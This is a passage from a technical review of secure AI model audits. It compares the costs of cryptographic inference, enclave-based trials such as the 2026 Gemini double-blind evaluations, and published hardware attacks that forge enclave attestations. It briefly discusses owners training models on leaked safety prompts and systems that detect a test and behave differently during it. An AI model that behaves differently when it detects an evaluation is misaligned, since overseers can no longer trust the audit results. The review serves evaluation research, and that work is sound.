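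| BumbleBee, scaled | 400 | 4–6.6 h | 5–7.6 years | about 3 PB |
| SIGMA, published, online only | 128 | 23 s | 64 h | 121 TB |
| SIGMA, scaled, online only | 400 | 80 s | 9 days | about 440 TB |

This traffic does not include SIGMA's keys. If their total size grows in proportion to prompt length, the 400-token audit needs about 8 PB of keys.

### From machine-hours to money

Cloud prices vary by provider, region and contract, so the parties should use their own quotes. As an illustration, assume $3 an hour for a machine with 64 virtual processors and 5 cents per gigabyte sent.

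With 8-token prompts, BumbleBee needs two machines for 55 days, or about 2,650 machine-hours. The machines cost $8,000 and the traffic costs $3,100, for a total of about $11,000. With 400-token prompts, the total is between $400,000 and $550,000. The unencrypted test would take about an hour on one graphics processor and cost a few dollars.

Such a budget needs a generous margin. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) reran BumbleBee on their own machines with 128-token prompts and measured 290 seconds for BERT and 287 for GPT-2, compared with the 153 and 184 seconds that Lu and colleagues had measured. Ma, Li and Schmid couldn't get the secure version to run on a graphics processor. An auditor should therefore time 10 or 20 public items of the right length on the machines and connection the audit will use before agreeing to a price.

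### How little the published figures can be compared

A pilot run is even more important because published figures rarely measure the same thing. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of 62 systems on eight points, including the type of model, the number of parties, the kind of attacker, how exactly the protocol reproduces the model, and whether the figures include offline work.

Only 395 pairs tested a compatible workload. Requiring the same fidelity to the original model left 277, and requiring the same security assumptions and cost accounting left 58. Only one pair, NEXUS and a 2026 system called Euston, passed all eight checks, because one paper reimplemented the other's system. Even these two papers differ on whether to include the user's preprocessing in the total time.

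The exact count depends on how Das and colleagues labelled the papers. They had a language model extract the same details independently, and it matched their labels for the number of parties in only 63% of papers and for the scope of the costs in 61%. They checked the disagreements against the papers and corrected 4% of all fields. Counting every unknown detail as a match raises the number of comparable pairs only to 93, so missing information isn't the main problem.

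An auditor therefore can't multiply speedups from different papers. If one paper reports a system three times as fast as BOLT and another reports a system twice as fast as the first, the second system may not be six times as fast as BOLT under any single set of conditions. Das and colleagues found cryptographic improvements in 49 of the 62 papers, but each of those papers also changed something else, such as the hardware, the model or the accounting.

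### No larger dense models since 2024

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. The largest one run under full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. Das and colleagues, who collected papers until July 2026, found nothing larger since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion parameters.

Even the figure of 13 billion parameters overstates what two parties have run by themselves. It comes from SIGMA, which needs a dealer and reports only its online phase. The 2023 figure of 7 billion comes from PUMA, which needs three servers. BumbleBee's LLaMA-7B run is a better guide for a two-party audit.

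Two results for larger models involve trade-offs. CryptoMoE runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE runs a 70-billion-parameter model under partial encryption. Das and colleagues exclude this result from their main trend because partial encryption gives weaker protection.

### Projections for 70 and 405 billion parameters

To estimate what larger models would need, Das and colleagues collected 256 measurements from 20 systems and extrapolated each system separately. For systems tested at several sizes, they fitted a power law,

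$$\text{cost} \propto P^\beta,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. For SIGMA's keys, $\beta$ is 0.72. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the key size by $(70/13)^{0.72} \approx 3.4$, so 419 GB becomes 1.4 TB.

BumbleBee has only one measurement on a large model, so Das and colleagues could not fit a curve. They assumed that computing time grows in proportion to model size $P$ and traffic in proportion to the square root of $P$. Under these assumptions, a model ten times as large would take 2.3 hours instead of 832 seconds, and would need 18 GB of traffic instead of 5.6 GB.

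The times in the next table are per token. The last column multiplies the 70-billion projection by 10,000, for one set of machines.

| System | 7–13 billion, published | 70 billion | 405 billion | 10,000 one-token answers at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online only | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s | 13 days, plus 14 PB of keys |
| PUMA | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h | 6 months |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h | 2.6 years |
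| NEXUS, batches of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min | 53 days |
| NEXUS, single queries | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h | 4.6 years |

PUMA's figure is for the second answer token, so it leaves out the time to process the prompt. NEXUS ran on four A100 graphics processors.

SIGMA's projection has the best support. When Das and colleagues fitted the curve without the 13-billion-parameter model, it predicted that model's time within 7.7% and its key size within 5.3%. But that model is less than twice the size of the next one down, whereas models with 70 and 405 billion parameters are about 5 and 31 times the size of the largest one measured. A power law doesn't account for sudden changes, such as a model that no longer fits in memory or a calculation that needs larger ciphertexts.

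BumbleBee's projection is less certain. Across the range of exponents Das and colleagues tested, 0.8 to 1.2, the 2.6-year estimate varies from 1.7 to 4.2 years. Starting from the published 7.96 minutes instead of 832 seconds gives 1.5 years for 8-token prompts. Das and colleagues treat the projections as order-of-magnitude estimates and conclude that private inference at 70 billion parameters has an overhead of a thousand to a hundred thousand times relative to ordinary inference.

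### What more machines can and can't fix

The items in a fixed test set don't depend on one another, so the parties can divide them among as many machines as they can rent. With 137 pairs of machines, BumbleBee's 2.6-year audit would take a week. The rental bill would stay the same, at about $140,000 under the assumed prices.

Adding pairs of machines also leaves the total traffic unchanged. At 18 GB per item, the 70-billion-parameter audit moves 180 TB, which takes 167 days on a 100 Mbps connection and less than two days on a 10 Gbps connection. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each pair sends about 105 Mbps on average, so one pair would slightly overload a 100 Mbps connection, while a 10 Gbps connection could serve about 95 pairs. The parties should therefore get a fast connection, or rent machines in the same data centre, before they add pairs.

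With SIGMA, extra machines only use up the keys faster. Once the dealer can't produce or deliver them quickly enough, the machines sit idle.

Adding more machines does little to shorten a single long answer, because the model produces its tokens one at a time. At 2.3 hours per token, a 100-token answer takes nearly ten days. The questions in an adaptive audit also have to run one after another.

Each extra pair also puts another copy of the weights on a machine the owner has to protect. For a valuable model, that may limit the number of pairs before the budget does.

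### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce computing and traffic is to use a smaller sample. Using 1,000 items instead of 10,000 cuts both by 90%. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error grows from about 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. That is often good enough unless the model is close to the pass mark or the audit compares small groups.

Shorter prompts also reduce the work, because with one-token answers nearly all of it goes into processing the prompt. If worked examples make up half of each prompt, removing them cuts the work by at least half. Removing them can also change the model's score, so the parties should agree on the prompt format beforehand and measure the effect on public items.

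If the audit needs longer answers, the parties can let a public model draft them. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* describes a method in which the private model checks several drafted tokens in one secure pass. This saves time because a pass over a few tokens takes about as long as a pass over one. If the private model accepts four tokens per pass on average, a 100-token answer needs 25 passes instead of 100. To raise the acceptance rate, the method also trains the two models to agree more closely. In an audit, the private model's owner should be wary of this step, because a public model trained to imitate the private one reveals part of the private model's behaviour.

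Batching helps most with homomorphic encryption, where batches of 32 make NEXUS about 30 times faster per token. For interactive protocols such as BumbleBee, batching hides network delays but doesn't remove the traffic. Any one-time setup, such as sending encrypted weights to the auditor in Nimbus, is spread over more items as the audit grows.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one CryptoMoE runs, send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights (experts). That model uses 2.8 of its 16.4 billion parameters for each token, so its multiplications could in principle take about a sixth of the work of a dense model of the same size. But the choice of experts depends on the hidden prompt, so the protocol has to conceal it. Running every expert for every token would conceal the choice but lose the whole reduction in work. CryptoMoE instead balances the load among the experts.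 If that balancing sends a token to a different expert than the deployed model would have used, the answer may change, so this method also needs a check on public items. It is available only if the owner's model is already a mixture-of-experts model.

### Audits that are affordable now

Testing a BERT-sized classifier is practical. With BumbleBee, 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take 18 days on one pair of machines with a 1 Gbps connection, or about two days on ten pairs with a faster connection. The test would cost around $6,000 under the assumed prices.

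For a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 400 tokens would take ten pairs about three to four weeks and cost roughly 40,000 to 55,000 dollars. That is expensive for a routine benchmark but reasonable for a test that decides whether a regulator approves a product. Transferring the 300 TB of traffic in that time requires a connection faster than 1 Gbps. If both sides accept a dealer that can deliver petabytes of keys, 10,000 questions on a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters are also feasible.

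Running the same 1,000 questions on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about as much computing as running 10,000 on the 7-billion-parameter model, so it would cost several hundred thousand dollars. A government or a large company could pay that. The greater risk is technical, since nobody has published a fully protected run on a dense model that large, and the first attempt could well run into problems that the projections leave out.

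Generating long free-text answers is too slow even with much smaller models. At BumbleBee's 8 minutes per token, one pair would need about a year and a half to generate 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each from a 7-billion-parameter model.

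## Trials between separate organisations

Nearly all the timings so far come from researchers who ran both sides of a protocol. Three published trials come closer to a real audit. A 2021 study of chest X-rays used two-party cryptography, while a 2024 pilot and a 2026 trial with two evaluations used secure enclaves. Only the 2026 trial tested a company's proprietary model on other organisations' secret test items.

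### Chest X-rays with CrypTFlow2

A hospital considering buying a diagnostic model would like to test it first on its own patients' images, without sending them to the vendor. Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tried this with CrypTFlow2, the protocol that compares hidden numbers by oblivious transfer. The hospital is the auditor and the vendor is the model owner.

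The model was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers and 7 million parameters. It takes an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels and gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. The 1,149 test images came from seven sites in the United States and India. Of these, 668 images of 500 patients came from a collection called CheXpert, and the other 481 made up the CARING500 set. Panels of radiologists supplied the correct answers.

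The researchers exported the model to a standard file format and removed the weights. CrypTFlow2 turned the stripped file into two programs, one that reads the weights on the vendor's machine and one that reads an image on the hospital's. The researchers checked that the hospital's copy contained no weights. The hospital side saw the architecture and the output probabilities for every image, and it calculated the scores itself.

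Each image took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary run. At that rate, one pair of machines would need 12 days and 69 TB for the whole test. Soin and colleagues point out that the images can run in parallel, so with enough machines the test could finish in the time it takes to process one. But the 3 Gbps connection they used could carry the traffic of only five or six pairs, so the test would still take at least two days, or about two months on a 100 Mbps connection.

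Soin and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, also called AUC. The average was 0.89 on CheXpert and 0.90 on CARING500, both with and without encryption. The largest change for a single finding was for enlarged hearts on CheXpert, where the score rose from 0.88 to 0.90 with encryption. The researchers reported no significant difference between encrypted and unencrypted results for any finding.

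The averages may hide a discrepancy. Soin and colleagues also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the model's outputs. The test measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of outputs below any one cutoff. On CARING500, this difference was 0.4 percentage points, or about two images. On CheXpert, it reached 7.6 points for enlarged hearts. The published p-value of 0.11 fits a sample of 500, so this is a difference of about 38 patients.

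This difference wasn't statistically significant in the test, because two separate samples of 500 patients often differ that much by chance. But both runs used the same patients, so chance in choosing them can't explain the difference. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, since the same model gave almost identical outputs on CARING500. The two runs may have handled patients with several images differently. However, their Brier scores, which measure how far probabilities are from the correct answers, matched to three decimal places. An item-by-item comparison would probably settle the question, but Soin and colleagues don't report one.

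The study was retrospective and used existing, carefully curated images. Soin and colleagues acknowledge that new patients in a working hospital could be a harder test. Two virtual machines, with a delay of only 0.3 milliseconds between them, played the roles of hospital and vendor. The model was an entry in a public competition, so no vendor had a product at stake.

Soin and colleagues argue that secure inference could still save time overall, because the legal agreements for sharing patient data can take weeks or months. That is plausible, but they leave the cost comparison to future work. A real hospital and vendor would still have to agree on the terms of the test.

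### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave runs the model on the real weights and test items with ordinary arithmetic, so it needs no approximations and is only slightly slower than normal. The two sides have to be sure that nobody can look inside the machine, including the company that operates it, and that the machine runs only the software they agreed on. Trask and colleagues describe how the enclave design in the 2026 trial is meant to provide this:

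1. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It creates a new key each time the enclave starts and keeps it in hardware that no software can read. Anyone who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.
2. The machine measures its software. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A change to any layer changes its hash.
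3. The processor signs a report that contains these hashes. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. Each party checks the attestation before it sends anything. It verifies the signature, compares the hashes with the values it expects, and looks for a random number that it supplied itself. Without that number, the operator could replay an old report from an honest machine.
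5. The parties send the weights and the test items over encrypted connections. The attestation includes the enclave's public key for these connections, so the operator can't divert them to another machine.
6. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved, sends the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

Large models also need a graphics processor, which has its own signing key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks both processors' reports before the owner releases the key that decrypts the model.

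A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get the same hash. The auditor can then read the source, or rely on someone else who has, and know that the enclave runs that code. But Intel and AMD keep the source code for the lowest layers secret, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

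Measurement also covers only what the machine hashes. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it reviewed WhatsApp's enclave system, according to its report *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One was that the system loaded configuration files after the measurement, which would have let an insider run malicious code without changing the hash.

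### Approving code that neither side wants to show

Attestation confirms only which program is running, so it would still be valid if the owner's code ran the model correctly but also sent the owner a copy of every prompt. Each side therefore has to approve the other's code before it runs, although the owner may regard its inference code as a trade secret and the auditor may want to hide its scoring method.

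OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, a system that manages these approvals. A party can black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. For example, the list could allow the owner's hidden code to multiply matrices and add vectors but not to open a network connection. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can't send the prompts anywhere, even without seeing the order of the calculations.

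None of this proves that the model in the enclave is the deployed one, so the owner still needs to commit to its weights, as in a two-party protocol.

### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined ran a small test in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, as far as they know, it was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

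The aim of the trial was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's test items.

Each organisation put its files on its own server, along with fake versions in the same format. A researcher could then write the test code using only the fakes and submit it with rules about who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed the code and signed it. An enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud then fetched the real files, ran the model, and returned the results to the researcher who had started the test.

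The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds for a test of five rows, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and writing and approving the computation took the rest. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list the time each organisation needed to get internal permission as a measure, but don't report it. For a real model, getting permission could easily take longer than everything else.

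The pilot showed that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence about security, since nobody had anything to gain by cheating. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, as in most two-party protocols. Larger models run on many graphics processors at once, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those processors could reveal proprietary information.

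### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary language model. This time both the developer and the evaluators had something to protect. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, ran the first evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

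The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They were designed to elicit help with things like cyberattacks, violent crime, and chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in that country. If either set leaked, it would be useless for later tests, because an owner could train its model to refuse those exact requests.

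The MLCommons test ran on one virtual machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave service. AVERI encrypted the prompts and received the full responses to judge, although in the general design that Trask and colleagues propose, the evaluator receives only aggregate figures. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

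In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call this the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class" model. The claim depends on that description, because MLCommons' MedPerf project had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google service, as Trask and colleagues mention. "Frontier class" is also generous for a model that runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Trask and colleagues say the next step is clusters of many processors, which the largest models need.

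### How well the prompts were hidden from Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their design and the actual trial. The most serious one concerns Google's inference code. The redaction method works only if the hidden code consists of calls to functions that the auditor can inspect. Gemini's code used proprietary functions, and rewriting it with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. As a result, the auditor could not inspect some of the code that processed the unencrypted prompts, and that code was not restricted to the agreed list. AVERI knew and accepted this.

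The model server communicated with other programs through a local channel, which probably made it harder for prompts to leave the machine. But Trask and colleagues don't show that the uninspected code had no other way to send data out.

The second gap is in the measurement, which let AVERI check that the enclave ran the operating system version Google had listed, but not confirm independently that this version came from the published source code. Google publishes the source code of the operating system in Confidential Space and the hashes to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same hash.

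Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. In the general design, each party checks the chip maker's signature itself and doesn't have to trust a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their arrangement requires more trust in Google.

This matters because an enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this trial, the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model owner, from whom the prompts had to be hidden. Google also vouched for the software, so it could in principle have approved a machine that ran something else, without help from a chip maker. Nothing suggests that it did, but Isaac and colleagues overstate what the auditors could verify when they write that Google "cannot see" the prompts.

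The trial still protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API would, because the enclave makes it very unlikely that they end up in training data by accident. But the auditors had to rely partly on Google's good faith for protection against a deliberate attempt to read the prompts.

The 2024 pilot was better in this respect. The enclave ran on Azure, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services, so none of the organisations asked to keep a secret also checked the machine. Public records would help too. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes systems that keep attestations in public logs, so outsiders can check later which code ran on a given day.

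### Missing results and the speed claim

Trask and colleagues don't report scores for either evaluation, the number of prompts or the running time, and the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined don't include these details either. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper for "findings", but it contains none about how safe the model is. As published, the trial is evidence that two organisations can run a proprietary model on secret prompts. It doesn't show whether the model did worse on them than on prompts it might have seen before, although finding this out is the main reason for hiding prompts.

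The paper puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%. This figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues didn't measure it in the trial. In a newer post, NVIDIA claims a best case of 98% of normal speed.

A test on a much larger model gave a slightly higher figure. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight graphics processors in an enclave hosted by Tinfoil. Tinfoil published the results on its blog, so this source too has a commercial interest. Ordinary inference was 6.7% slower with the enclave's protection than without it. In another test of ordinary inference, the time rose from 0.445 to 0.494 seconds, or 11%.

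When Pour Demain added tools that record the model's internal values, the overhead for GLM-5.1 rose to 33%. Normally, the main processor saves the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The recording tools don't work with this shortcut, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted link. Auditors can expect an overhead of about a third if they study the model's internals, compared with roughly 5 to 10% if they only need its answers.

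Both figures are far smaller than the 3,000-fold slowdown in the X-ray study. Computing time isn't the main obstacle for enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort, which is consistent with the 28 minutes needed to test five rows in 2024.

### Developments since the Gemini evaluations

No further trial between two organisations appears to have followed the August 2026 announcement, but the infrastructure is still developing. In September, the company OPAQUE released a standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the owner's conditions. This could make owners more willing to run audits on another company's cloud. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics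 processor, so passing it provides little evidence about real hardware. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing private inference for its users, and the same technology could hide an auditor's prompts.

Nobody appears to have published a two-party cryptographic audit of a proprietary language model. The X-ray study is still the closest example, but it used a far smaller network and involved no commercial secret.

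In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) announces a service from Belfort, a start-up that builds encrypted computing systems. Belfort says the service runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data at two tokens per second. ROSETTA needs more than five minutes per token for a model of the same size on one graphics processor, so the claimed speed needs independent testing that also covers the hardware involved. Llama's weights are public, so the service protects only the user's prompt, whereas an audit would have to protect the weights too.

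## Choosing between cryptography, secure hardware and a trusted intermediary

The possible arrangements for running the model on the test items differ mainly in whom each side has to trust during the run. TRUCE, an open-source platform that Rajore and colleagues built for testing models on private benchmarks, is based on five of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Whom the auditor must trust | Whom the owner must trust |
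|---|---|---|
| The auditor uses the owner's API | the owner | nobody |
| The auditor runs the model itself | nobody | the auditor |
| A third party runs the model | the third party | the third party |
| An enclave runs the model | the hardware maker | the hardware maker |
| The two sides use secure computation | nobody, if the cryptography holds | nobody, if the cryptography holds |

In TRUCE, the auditor runs the model only if the weights are already public. The owner then doesn't need to keep them secret, but it still relies on the auditor to run the test correctly.

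The system in TRUCE requires more trust than the last row suggests. TRUCE uses SIGMA, which assumes that both parties are semi-honest, so each side has to trust the other to run the agreed code. Both sides also have to trust SIGMA's dealer. To trust nobody, the parties need a maliciously secure protocol without a dealer, which is far slower.

### What TRUCE measured

Rajore and colleagues timed the last three arrangements on machines with one H100 graphics processor each. VGG16 is an image classifier, and Airavata is a language model for Hindi.

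| Model | Test items | Third party (s per item) | Enclave (s per item) | SIGMA (s per item) | SIGMA, total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.33 | 3.2 TB |
| BERT-base | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.3 | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.2 | 76 TB |
| Llama2-7B | 5,153 | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 199 TB |

At these rates, the whole Llama2-7B test takes about four and a half minutes with a third party or in an enclave, and 17.6 hours with SIGMA. The rates are averages over only ten items, and the language-model items had 100 tokens each.

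The 17.6 hours also depend on a 24 Gbps connection. On a 1 Gbps connection, the traffic alone would take 18 days. The reported traffic is 39 GB per item, far less than the 255 GB of keys per query that Das and colleagues list for SIGMA on a model of this size, so it probably excludes the keys the dealer sends.

### How the options compare

| | Trusted intermediary | Enclave | Two-party cryptography |
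|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model so far | whatever fits on its machines | about 744 billion parameters | 7 billion, or 13 billion with a dealer |
| Slowdown | none | usually 1–18% | 230 to 1,500 times in TRUCE, and more without a dealer |
| What could leak | everything, after one break-in or betrayal | everything, if someone breaks the hardware or the approved code is bad | the architecture, prompt lengths and whatever the result gives away |
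| Proof of correct execution | the intermediary's word | a signed attestation | authenticated shares and a zero-knowledge proof, which semi-honest protocols lack |
| Inspecting failures | the intermediary can read every prompt and answer | approved code can release chosen answers | the parties can open chosen answers |

A trusted intermediary is the best choice for understanding failures. Its staff can notice that a question was ambiguous or that the model refused to answer, then rerun the item with different settings. With cryptography or secure hardware, the parties have to decide beforehand what anyone may see.

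Enclaves offer proof of execution with the least overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which the enclave hashes the model's weights, the private inputs and the output, and signs a statement that links them. An auditor could compare the hash of the weights with the owner's published commitment and recompute the hash of its own test items. The signed statement and these checks serve the same purpose as the zero-knowledge proof in a two-party protocol.

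A signed attestation is worthless if an attacker can forge it, however, and since 2025 researchers have found several ways to do so.

### Forged attestations

Some of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. In the TEE.fail attack, the board only observes the traffic between them. An enclave's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a root cause of the problem. For example, if 0 always becomes "K7" and 1 always becomes "Q2" at one address, an attacker who has learned this can read a secret bit stored there from its ciphertext.

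The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys this way, in some cases from fully updated machines, and then used stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. A model owner with such a key could present an ordinary computer as an enclave, and the auditor would send it the test items.

DDRop, an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026, interferes with memory instead of observing its traffic. The parts for the attack board cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). Suppose the memory holds an encrypted 5 and the processor writes an 8. The board makes the memory module discard the write, so the processor later reads the 5 again. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor has no indication that it is out of date.

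De Meulemeester and colleagues used this against TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. They started their own virtual machine and replaced the hash of its software with the hash of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false hash. An auditor could check that report properly and still send its test items to software that copies them. A stronger optional mode of TDX protects other customers' machines from tampering but doesn't prevent this forgery.

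Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud host can skip two steps while an AMD server starts up. The server then never sets up the table that controls access to protected memory, but reports that it has. This lets the host read the protected memory and forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that achieves the same result by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD processor.

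The encrypted connection to the enclave is another weak point. In the design behind the 2026 Gemini trial, the public key in the attestation is meant to stop the connection from being diverted to another machine. But SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented diversion to a compromised machine. The article doesn't list the seven, so it isn't clear whether the trial's method was among them.

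### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD don't take responsibility for defending against most physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to the DDRop attack, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

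AMD and Intel do respond to software attacks. AMD released firmware updates against Fabricked. When researchers showed that a malicious host could infer data from timing and cache behaviour, Intel said in *TDXRay* (2026) that programs in the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. AMD also mitigates one physical attack, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model.

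Guarded data centres are harder for outsiders to attack physically because, as *TEE Anchor* argues, someone has to install the interposer. But DDRop's board takes only minutes to install, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get access. In the Gemini trial, the guards worked for the company from which the auditors were hiding their prompts. An auditor that relies on an enclave should therefore insist on a data centre that neither side runs.

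### Whether both sides need secrecy

This effort makes sense only if an audit must keep both the model and the test data secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it must. Evaluators may be unable to check an owner's promise to keep no data from its API. Since these evaluations are voluntary, an owner that dislikes the auditor's terms can refuse to take part. Most earlier proposals for secure audits protect only the model and let the owner see the whole test.

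Bucknall and colleagues suggest sometimes hiding the metric too. They point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from inputs such as steering wheel position and ran differently during it. Secure computation can't hide a metric that the protocol computes, so an auditor that wants to keep its metric secret has to receive the predictions and score them itself.

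A contract may be enough for some audits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could deal with auditors who use a model's logits to extract information about it. A contract is less useful for protecting test items. It can forbid the owner to train on them, but the auditor would struggle to detect a breach. A contract is probably still the right choice for a benchmark that the auditor can easily replace.

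Another objection is that the technology doesn't reduce the most laborious parts of an audit, since most of the effort in enclave audits already goes into legal agreements and code review. Cryptography would still require contracts, and someone would have to review the protocol software. This is a reason not to use the technology for a one-off audit of a harmless benchmark, but a much weaker one for a series of audits that reuse the same code and contract.

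The hardest objection to answer seems to be that secrecy makes an audit difficult to contest. An owner whose model fails can't see the questions, so it can't show that they were wrong or unfair. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny compelling, and propose having an independent body accredit evaluators and keeping only sensitive tests secret.

Rajore and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which a reviewer inspects $\kappa$ randomly chosen test items. If less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the items are sound, the chance that every inspected item is sound is at most about $\alpha^\kappa$. For $\alpha = 0.95$ and 100 inspected items, that is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The auditor must first commit to all its items, so that it can't show the reviewer a better set. It must also prove that it used the same items in the audit, which is easy in an enclave but requires a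 zero-knowledge proof in a two-party protocol.

This check reveals 100 items to the reviewer, and it still doesn't let the owner dispute a particular failure. The auditor could allow that by publishing the items when it retires them.

Secrecy also prevents the owner from helping the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read an outside evaluator's report on one of their models and realised they could have helped the evaluator find more concerning behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover things the owner already knows.

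### Whether people would contribute their data

A fairness audit also needs group labels such as ethnicity, which often have to come from the people concerned. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing such data for multi-party computation audits of hiring software.

Participants' answers depended on how the researchers asked. When they ranked an audit's features directly, they put privacy risks first, such as the type of data and how the audit would protect it. When they chose between complete scenarios, the payment and the audit's purpose mattered more. They trusted research centres more than companies, and preferred split storage to anonymisation alone. Surprisingly, requests for more data made them more willing to take part, perhaps because they thought the data would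 then contribute more to fairness.

These were hypothetical choices, so actual participation could be lower. It could also differ between groups, and an audit can't measure how the software treats a minority if few of its members take part.

The protocol in the study by He and colleagues also has a weakness, because it relies on a third party to delete people's labels. The third party uses a random number $r$ to split a person's label $x$ into two shares, $x + r$ and $x - r$, which average to $x$. It keeps one share and gives the other to the hiring company. He and colleagues write that no party alone can infer the label, but the third party sees it before splitting it. In *Blind Justice*, users split their own labels, which avoids the problem.

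### What policy asks for

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by He and colleagues, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias if they use "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures". Multi-party computation is one way to meet this condition, but the Act doesn't prescribe it. The condition protects the people in the data and doesn't require an auditor to hide its test items from the model's owner. Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and these experts could serve as a trusted intermediary.

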